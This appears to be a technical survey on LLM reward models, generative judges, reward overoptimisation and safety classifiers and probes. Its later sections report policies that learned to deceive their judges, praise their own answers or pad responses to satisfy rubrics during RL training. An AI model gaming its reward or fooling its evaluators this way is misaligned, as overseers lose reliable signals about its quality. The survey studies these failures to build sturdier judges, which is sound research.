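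The method also kept the highest accuracy when the researchers tried to make a bad response win by inserting a command to choose it or a paraphrase of the instruction. But a response can make its question easy to guess and still be false. A reward based on p(q|a) would be high for "The capital of Australia is Sydney", because the question is clear from the answer. For harmful requests, the reward can even favor the wrong response, since complying reveals the request better than a brief refusal does. Wang and colleagues excluded the safety questions for this reason and suggest reversing the reward there, which would require knowing in advance which requests the model should refuse.

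## Do judges that write their verdict generalise better than scalar reward models?

Judges that write their verdict usually beat scalar reward models on data unlike their training data. On familiar data the two are close, and the scalar model is sometimes ahead. However, in most of the experiments that found this pattern, the written verdict is not the only difference between the two. The judge may also compare two responses side by side, reason in writing, average many samples or learn from a stronger model's explanations.

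### From a verdict to a score

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to check solutions to mathematical problems and word puzzles. In the simplest version, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" follows each problem and solution, and the model learns to continue with the right word. The score of a new solution is the probability of "Yes":

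r(q, a) = p(Yes | q, a)

The model therefore keeps its pretrained output layer, while a scalar model has to learn its added layer from scratch.

In the longer version, the model first writes a step-by-step check z. Zhang and colleagues sample K = 32 checks and average the results:

r(q, a) = (1/K) Σₖ p(Yes | q, a, zₖ)

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. If three checks gave probabilities of 0.98, 0.03 and 0.01, the score would be 0.34. A model that has just pointed out an error will nearly always answer "No", so a single check probably gives a score close to 0 or 1, and averaging several checks allows finer distinctions.

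Other judges read two responses together and answer "A" or "B". *Reward Auditor* (2025) takes the log-probability of the letter as the reward. Such a judge may favour whichever response comes first, a bias that a scalar model can't have if it scores each response separately. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, reduce it by running the judge in both orders:

r(q, a) = ½ [ p(A | a comes first) + p(B | a comes second) ]

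A response that wins with probability 0.9 in first place and 0.5 in second place gets 0.7. The correction doubles the number of passes.

### Verdicts without reasoning

Wang and colleagues' comparison is useful because none of the models they trained writes any reasoning. They trained scalar models and two-response judges on 400,000 samples from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, starting from Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. The unfamiliar test sets were RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table shows how often each model picked the better response:

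| Model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| 8B scalar with added next-token loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| 8B bare verdict | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 8B bare verdict with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| 8B GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| 3B scalar | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| 3B scalar with added next-token loss | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
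| 3B bare verdict | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| 3B GRAM | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

At both sizes, the plain scalar model does better than the bare verdict on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. This may be because scalar training damages what the language model learned in pretraining. If so, continuing to train the scalar model to predict text as well should help. With 8 billion parameters, this closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench and most of it on HHH-Alignment, but with 3 billion it made the scalar model worse on all three tests.

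*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the scalar model and the bare-verdict judge both scored about 73% to 74% on held-out pairs, but the judge did better on RewardBench, scoring 78.9%. The difference was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. Both scored around 94% on held-out data, but on the reasoning part of RewardBench the judge scored 70.8% and the scalar model did worse than chance.

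The benefit may come from the judge's input rather than its written verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that their judge overfits less because its training is noisier, with an instruction and two responses in every sequence. This would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that a yes-or-no model, which read one response at a time, was no better than a scalar model on reworded responses. But seeing both responses can't be enough, because the PairRM model that Mahan and colleagues trained, which compares two responses without writing a verdict, did worse than their bare-verdict judge on RewardBench. A verdict token may help mainly when the judge compares responses directly. To check this, researchers could train a yes-or-no judge and a two-response judge on the same 400,000 samples.

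Scalar models can also generalise better with different training. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) added ratings of several attributes to the usual ranking loss. Trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback samples plus the ratings, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 83.2% on HHH-Alignment, against 79.6% for the next best method in that comparison. This is higher than either bare-verdict score in the table above, although the two studies used different base models and made different use of extra data.

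### GRAM's two stages

GRAM's best results depend on a first stage that needs no preference labels. For each prompt q, the model learns to write two responses, one after the other:

L₁ = −ln π(a₁, a₂ | q)

Like a pseudo-generative classifier, GRAM learns the text first and then learns to give the verdict on labelled pairs. It still classifies with p(y|x).

The first stage seems to account for most of GRAM's lead over the bare verdict. When models with and without it both used label smoothing, the first stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.4 points on RewardBench and 5.9 on HHH-Alignment. Wang and colleagues also used only 5,000 labelled examples to adapt models to judging summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage, 67.4% when the first stage used general responses with all summaries removed, 71.6% with the summaries left in, and 74.7% when it used only summaries.

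In Li and colleagues' experiment on CivilComments, by contrast, learning the text before the label did not help the worst group. Their model was trained from scratch and tested on whether it avoided a shortcut, while GRAM started from a pretrained model and was tested on new kinds of prompts and responses. The scalar models in the table did not go through the first stage, so the results don't show whether that stage helps only judges that write a verdict.

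In the second stage, label smoothing trains the judge to give the preferred letter a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Let d be the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and the wrong letter, so that the right letter has probability σ(d). The loss is

L₂ = −(1 − ε) ln σ(d) − ε ln σ(−d)

Since ln σ(−d) = ln σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

L₂ = −ln σ(d) + εd

The first term has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large margins. With ε = 0.1, the setting in GRAM, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.33 at d = 2.2 and rises to 0.60 at d = 6. Without smoothing, the model could always lower its loss by becoming more confident.

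Wang and colleagues see this as a link between generative and discriminative reward models. The link is only partial, because each Bradley–Terry reward depends on one response, whereas each of GRAM's logits depends on both. A scalar model could use the same regularised loss, so the derivation doesn't explain why a written verdict should generalise better. Label smoothing by itself changed the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by less than one point on each unfamiliar test set, although Wang and colleagues found it critical in the full method.

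### What written reasoning adds

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how reasoning can help. In a school mathematics problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and gives a total of $8 instead of $16. The scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning verifier recalculated the price, found the error and scored it 0.0015.

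Liu and colleagues collected the results for both kinds of verifier, partly by reading them off published graphs. Each verifier picked the best of 16 or 32 candidate solutions, and the table shows how many problems this solved:

| Test | Difference from training | Scalar | Reasoning, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | Longer lists of words | about 37% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | None | about 91% | 93.4% |
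| MATH (competition mathematics) | Harder problems | about 39% | 44.6% |
| MMLU (mathematics questions) | New source | 53.0% | 56.1% |

The lead is larger on the three shifted tests, but this is weak evidence that reasoning helps more under a shift. The improvement is about 27% of the remaining errors on GSM8K but only 9% on MATH. No verifier can succeed if all the candidates are wrong, which probably happens more often on MATH. In a second set of experiments, run by Khalifa and colleagues and included by Liu and colleagues, the generative verifier led by 3 to 7 points on familiar tests and by 4 and 9 points on unfamiliar ones.

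The generative verifiers in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiments also had richer training data. They learned from explanations written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had seen a reference solution, while the scalar verifiers learned only whether each solution was right. Some of the generative verifiers' lead may come from those explanations.

Mahan and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model on its own reasoning. The model wrote judgements of the training pairs, and they then used DPO to train it to favour judgements that reached the right verdict over those that didn't. After training on UltraFeedback, this reasoning judge scored 81.9% on RewardBench with 32 votes, 3 points more than the bare verdict. Voting had added 3.8 points, so a single sample would score about 78%, roughly the same as the bare verdict. After training on UltraInteract, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%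 on the reasoning part of RewardBench, against 70.8% for the bare verdict. Voting added only 4.9 points on RewardBench as a whole, so most of that lead must have come from the reasoning itself.

The reasoning judge succeeds partly because it forgets less. Before training on UltraInteract, the same Llama model with a prompt and 32 votes already scored 76.6% on the reasoning part and 78.0% on the rest. Training raised the reasoning score by more than 10 points and lowered the other score by 3. The scalar model, trained on the same pairs, scored below chance on the reasoning part.

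Written reasoning doesn't guarantee good generalisation. When Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its own correct judgements, accuracy barely changed. When they trained it on explanations written with the right verdict already given, the judge did well on familiar data but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. In another experiment, training began with judgements from a larger Llama model and continued for two more rounds. Accuracy stayed near 70% on UltraFeedback but fell from 77.1% to 63.4% on RewardBench.

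The cleanest test of reasoning comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model to give either an immediate verdict or a verdict after reasoning, so the same weights produce both. The tests were RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which asks for objective judgements on difficult tasks:

| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
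|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| Verdict after reasoning | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |

Neither the output layer nor the training data can explain this 6.6-point difference, though the reasoning mode got an extra stage of reinforcement learning. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 25.7% of cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 18.1%.

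Scalar scores can benefit from reasoning too. Ankner and colleagues' model writes a critique and then produces a Bradley–Terry reward, and Mahan and colleagues describe its benefits as similar to those of their own judge. This supports the view that the written reasoning matters more than the written verdict in such models.

### Fixed depth and extra steps

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue on theoretical grounds that written reasoning should help. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential computations it can do before it outputs a score. Each token of written reasoning allows another pass through the layers. They conclude that some quantities are too complex to compute in a single pass, even with a larger model.

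They tested this on value models, which are related to reward models but have a different task. A value model reads an unfinished solution and predicts how likely a particular language model is to complete it correctly. Scalar value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors, while models that reasoned first improved with size. Shan and colleagues then measured the mean squared error of both kinds on increasingly unfamiliar problems:

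| Shift from training | Problems | Error with reasoning | Error of scalar model | Error reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepScaleR | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Mild | MATH500 | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% |
| Moderate | AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% |
| High | GPQA (science questions) | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% |

Reasoning reduced the error by a larger share on every shifted dataset, but the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the shift. The absolute reduction was largest on MATH500, the mildest shift. The reasoning model's prompt also gave the size and average success rate of the language model it was evaluating, which is an advantage unrelated to reasoning. In a separate test, removing these hints raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058. A correct success rate would be especially useful on unfamiliar problems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

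### Comparisons at equal cost

Reasoning judges look less attractive when their rivals get the same amount of computation. For problems with a definite answer, the simplest alternative is to sample many solutions and choose the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with a judge that reasons about each solution. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost as much as

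C = S(1 + λV)

solutions without checks. The fine-tuned judge's checks could be twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. At that rate, 32 solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 2,080 unchecked solutions.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, the judge needed 8 times as much computation to match the accuracy of choosing the most common answer, and 128 times as much to beat that method's best result by 3.8%. The judge helped more on the hardest problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%.

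Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, added a scalar model to the comparison. They trained a small one, with 1.5 billion parameters, to score solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model. Used alone to pick one of 32 solutions on AIME 2025, it reached 60.8%, below the 66.6% of the most common answer. It did better in combination with the count of each answer:

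score(answer) = mean r − α ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions, n is how many of them give this answer, and α is 0.5. Suppose one solution out of 32 gives an answer with a reward of 0.95, and 15 others give a different answer with a mean reward of 0.6. The penalties are 0.87 and 0.11, so the first answer scores 0.08 and the more common one is chosen with 0.49. This method reached 69.1%. It also helped on GPQA, where it scored 65.6%, compared with 63.5% for choosing the most common answer, even though the scalar model had trained only on mathematics.

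Scoring 32 solutions with the scalar model took 2% as much compute as writing them. One round of checks by Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge, took about 76 times as much compute as the scalar scoring. At equal running times, the scalar combination beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points on AIME 2025. Heimdall did better when both methods had more compute, starting at about the amount needed to write 35 solutions per problem.

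These results compare whole systems, not the accuracy of individual judgements. The scalar combination performs better on small compute budgets because it leaves more computation for writing solutions. A developer who has to judge one existing response can't use that computation to generate alternatives and count their answers, so the reasoning judge's extra accuracy may be worth the extra computation.

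Voting may also be an inefficient way to use a judge's computation. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares up to 64 votes with a method that splits a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and checks each one. At every budget shown, this method caught at least as many incorrect solutions as voting did with the same number of tokens and the same limit on wrongly rejected solutions.

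### Where scalar models win

With enough data, a scalar model can match a reasoning judge. Wu and colleagues compare their model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. The scalar model scores higher on RewardBench (93.7% against 91.9% for the reasoning mode) and JudgeBench (73.4% against 72.4%), but lower on RM-Bench (82.6% against 88.2%). But it was trained on 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used about 20,000 examples.

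The difference on RM-Bench may reflect reliance on style. Style favours the better response in the benchmark's easy cases and the worse one in its hard cases, so a model that relies less on style would do worse on the easy cases and better on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in the generative models when they compared publicly available generative and scalar reward models. The models also differed in size and training data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

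RewardBench has a formatting problem that affects many of the comparisons above. Wu and colleagues point out that in its mathematics questions, the preferred solution often puts the result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". The format can therefore raise or lower a model's score on these questions. The scalar model that scored below chance after training on UltraInteract must have followed a misleading cue, plausibly the formatting.

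The accuracy of judges that write their verdict also depends heavily on the underlying language model. Liu and colleagues report that a model's accuracy as a judge is closely related to its reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and code. That would fit the below-chance scores of small prompted judges on RewardBench 2.

### Reasoning only when needed

A hybrid can save much of the time spent on reasoning by reasoning only about difficult cases. Wu and colleagues' model first gives an immediate verdict, which takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for full reasoning. It then reasons only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B", and the other reflects how much probability goes to irrelevant words. The immediate verdict only chooses between two responses, so the hybrid doesn't contain a scalar reward model in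 the usual sense, although Wu and colleagues call the verdict "scalar-style".

The hybrid averaged 84.3% on the three benchmarks, about the same as reasoning every time, with 22.5% fewer tokens. It accepted the immediate verdict in 5,687 of 14,632 cases. Of those verdicts, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64. Wu and colleagues calculate that a perfect choice between the two modes would give 90.3% on JudgeBench. That ceiling is inflated by chance, since a perfect choice between two independent coin flips would be right 75% of the time.

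Other hybrids use two separate models. In one by Xu and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reward model passes uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The pair scored 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 92.0% and 87.9% for the single-model hybrid.

Both designs can fail when the fast model is confidently wrong. Shortcuts are likely to cause such errors, because a cue that was reliable in training can make the model confident even when it is misleading. The single-model hybrid reasoned more often on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, saving 6.2% of tokens compared with 39.1%. But JudgeBench is difficult in general, and a model may still be confident about an easy-looking case in which a familiar cue is misleading.

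## What happens when a model is trained against the judge?

Developers test judges on responses collected in advance, but in reinforcement learning the judge scores new responses from the model being trained, called the policy. Training leads the policy to produce more of the responses that the judge overrates. The judge's errors therefore cause the distribution shift, and high accuracy on a fixed test set gives little protection against it.

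Suppose a judge has a test accuracy of 99.9% but gives its highest score to the 0.1% of responses it misjudges, all of which are bad. If a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated and the developer keeps a bad response.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the policy's outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark predicted best-of-n sampling performance well, but that high accuracy was necessary, not sufficient, for success in reinforcement learning. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs,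 but on independent tests one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller scalar reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

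The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. They called this overoptimisation. The curves depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, d = √KL(π ‖ π_init). The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the new policy's responses. The best fits were:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d (α − γd)

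reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − γ log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and γ describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. Both values differ between methods. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

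Larger proxies and more preference data reduced overoptimisation. A penalty on the KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Simple noise can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the expected gold score keeps rising. The proxy must therefore have some other kind of error. One plausible candidate is a shortcut that stops working when the policy takes it to extremes.

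Reading the reward from log-probabilities doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain in gold reward is at most

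σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), moving further from the starting policy risks overoptimisation without raising this limit.

The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √ln M, which increases by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, so they don't test the formula on trained policies.

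### Optimising a likelihood-based reward

These experiments don't cover rewards from a likelihood model of good responses, but one can derive what optimising such a reward would do. Leaving out the prompt, let

r(a) = ln [ p_good(a) / p_ref(a) ]

where p_good is a model of good responses and p_ref is the policy before training. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β looks for the policy π that maximises

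E_π[ r(a) ] − β KL(π ‖ p_ref)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms turns this into

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(a) = p_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a prior, p_ref, on the evidence provided by the reward. The formula itself is older, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory.

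Substituting the likelihood-based reward gives

π*(a) ∝ p_ref(a) [ p_good(a) / p_ref(a) ]^(1/β)

At β = 1, p_ref cancels and the best policy is p_good. Reinforcement learning would then only teach the policy to imitate good responses, which ordinary fine-tuning does more directly. At β = 0.5, the best policy is proportional to p_good²/p_ref, which exaggerates the differences between good responses and the policy's usual ones.

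The table gives an example with three possible responses and invented probabilities:

| Response | p_ref | p_good (best policy at β = 1) | Best policy at β = 0.5 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Correct answer | 40% | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Correct answer with flattery | 10% | 30% | 56% | 89% |

A weaker penalty almost eliminates wrong answers, but it also makes plain correct answers rarer than they were before training. Flattering answers have the highest ratio of p_good to p_ref, so they become the most common, whether or not the flattery makes them better.

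If the good responses are those from p_ref that a rater approved, Bayes' rule gives p_good(a)/p_ref(a) = P(good|a)/P(good). The best policy at β = 0.5 then has the same distribution as responses from p_ref that two independent raters both approved, and at β = 0.25 the number of raters rises to four. The exact reward has a ceiling because P(good|a) can't exceed 1.

An estimated reward has no such ceiling. Suppose a nonsensical response has a probability of one in a billion under p_ref, but p_good mistakenly gives it one in a million. At β = 1, the best policy produces it once in a million responses. At β = 0.5, it makes up only 0.06% of the policy's responses, but at β = 0.25 it makes up 99%. Actual training might never sample such a rare response and so never reinforce it, but a language model can produce a vast number of other responses, some of which are likely to be overrated too.

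Using ln(p_good/p_bad) as the reward, which compares good responses with bad ones, strengthens the exaggeration. If 30% of the original policy's responses are good, the best policy in this example flatters 75% of the time even at β = 1. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. Without this penalty, the best policy for either reward would always give the response with the highest ratio.

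### Good rankings, weak rewards

Judges that write a verdict have a further problem, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preferences, with written explanations for the generative ones. The generative models were much better at ranking pairs of responses but only slightly better as a source of rewards. The table shows the scores of a policy that reasons before it answers, after training with reward models of two sizes:

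| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | MATH-500, 3B reward model | MATH-500, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Scalar | 30.5 | 33.2 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 31.4 | 35.8 | 44.8 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins against other samples | 36.4 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
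| Generative, wins against fixed responses, 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 48.6 |

In the third row, the reward is the probability that the judge prefers a new response to a reference response from the same policy. Wang and colleagues explain that this probability is often close to 0 or 1 once the judge has reasoned. It also measures the judge's confidence, which may differ from how much better the response is. The size of the difference in quality matters in training, as it did for the reward margins of scalar and implicit models.

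The training algorithm can make this worse. GRPO, which most of the experiments below use, samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses get 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.997, the rescaled rewards are about 0.9, −0.3, 0.9 and −1.5, so noise in the third decimal place becomes a strong training signal.

The remedy, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses the judge only to compare responses and bases each response's reward on its number of wins. A response that beats six of eight opponents gets a reward of six times a constant. The opponents are either the other responses in the group or a fixed set written by a reference policy. Taking a majority vote for each comparison helped further in most settings.

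The gains on MATH-500 are more convincing because its answers are either right or wrong. But the explanation is probably incomplete. Removing the judge's reasoning should make its probabilities less extreme, yet it changed the AlpacaEval 2 scores by no more than one point. Much of the benefit may come from comparing each response with several opponents instead of one, which also takes more computation. The main results don't include a scalar model with rewards based on rank, so we can't tell whether ranking helps generative models in particular.

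*SHE* (2025) reports a similarly small advantage for ordinary generative rewards on an online shopping search task. Training with a generative reward model raised the F1 score by 0.62 points, compared with 0.27 points for a scalar one.

### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with judges that write a score from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model. They trained smaller judges on its scores, used these to train policies, and had the gold judge score the results. Agreement in this table is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

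| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge on fixed responses | Policy's score from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
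| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses didn't predict the gold scores of policies trained against it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, but policies trained against it got much higher gold scores. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall in gold scores, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

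However, the high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples from one such policy and found that it consistently deceived the gold judge, as it had learned to do, instead of answering well. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, ahead of several much stronger models.

A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its errors. A policy that exploits those errors in the judge would then exploit them in the gold judge too, and the rising gold score would be a sign of shared errors rather than robustness. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that reasoning judges failed in the usual way when they hadn't learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

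*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite. It compared judges that answer immediately with judges that think first, again using a learned gold judge. The thinking judges did better on static tests, but the immediate ones trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, all except the one with the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters). The paper suggests that thinking judges may learn reasoning that supports the right verdicts on training data but becomes unreliable as the policy changes. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

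### Panels and rubrics

A panel of several strong judges is less likely to share the training judge's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the training judge checks each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checks its decisions. The researchers measured the share of criteria newly satisfied by the policy, according to the training judge, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

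Using a stronger judge didn't fix problems with the rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more incorrect claims.

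Mahmoud and colleagues also used likelihoods to monitor training, rather than as a reward. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the average log-probability per token that the same policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising long after that peak. Developers could use this difference to decide when to stop training without running a panel, though each setting had only one training run.

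### Making the judge harder to exploit

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that generative judges have also rewarded essentially empty responses during training, and that retraining the judge reduced this. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy learned to praise its own answers. Adding criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks solved the problem in those experiments. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from the reference model, and that an LLM judge preferred their answers.

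In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from those judgements through DPO. The answer format suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and 55% of the wrong answers passed even when judges from three families had to agree.

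When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Written reasoning seems to help only if the judge reaches its conclusion independently. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, with the judge solving the problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

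Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only when the judge can solve the problem and a program can compare the final answers. On coding problems, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly easier to mislead, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

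## What does this mean for safety classifiers and monitors?

A safety classifier has to run on all of a product's traffic, almost none of which is harmful, so cost and false alarms restrict the choice of design more than they do for reward models. No developer appears to have described a deployed safety classifier that scores p(x|y). The idea takes the least compute to test with a probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations, but likelihood-based probes have shown no consistent advantage so far when the data change.

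### What current designs model

An encoder classifier, such as BERT with an added output layer, is a discriminative model of p(y|x).

Other safety classifiers are language models that output a label. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system from Anthropic with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the response. The input classifier puts the prompt into a template that explains the task, then predicts the label as the next token. The output classifier has to stop a harmful response while the guarded model is still writing it. After each token, an added linear layer gives the probability that the full response will be harmful. Its training loss is

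L = λ L_text(x) + Σₜ L_label( y, p(y | x₁, …, xₜ) )

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, L_label is the cross-entropy on the label, and λ sets the balance between them.

The text term in the loss is the closest this system comes to modelling the input. But the model predicts the text without being given the label, so it learns p(x) rather than p(x|y), and Sharma and colleagues use the term only for regularisation. The loss resembles that of a pseudo-generative classifier. In Li and colleagues' experiment on CivilComments, a pseudo-generative classifier did no better than a discriminative one on the worst group.

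Several developers have released safety models that cover many kinds of harm. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, cite LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard as examples, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers. They add that developers often prompt a general language model to act as a monitor, without special training. All of these models give a verdict conditional on the text, even when they write out their reasoning first.

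Probes are also usually discriminative. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's newer system, in which a probe estimates

p(harmful | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where hₜ contains the guarded model's activations at token t, and w and b are learned. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses the same form, a learned score passed through σ, and compares several ways of combining the activations of different tokens.

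Developers don't publish everything about their safeguards, so one could be using an undisclosed system that scores p(x|y). Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they left out some details for security reasons.

### The cost of checking everything

The first version of Anthropic's system that people tried to break refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

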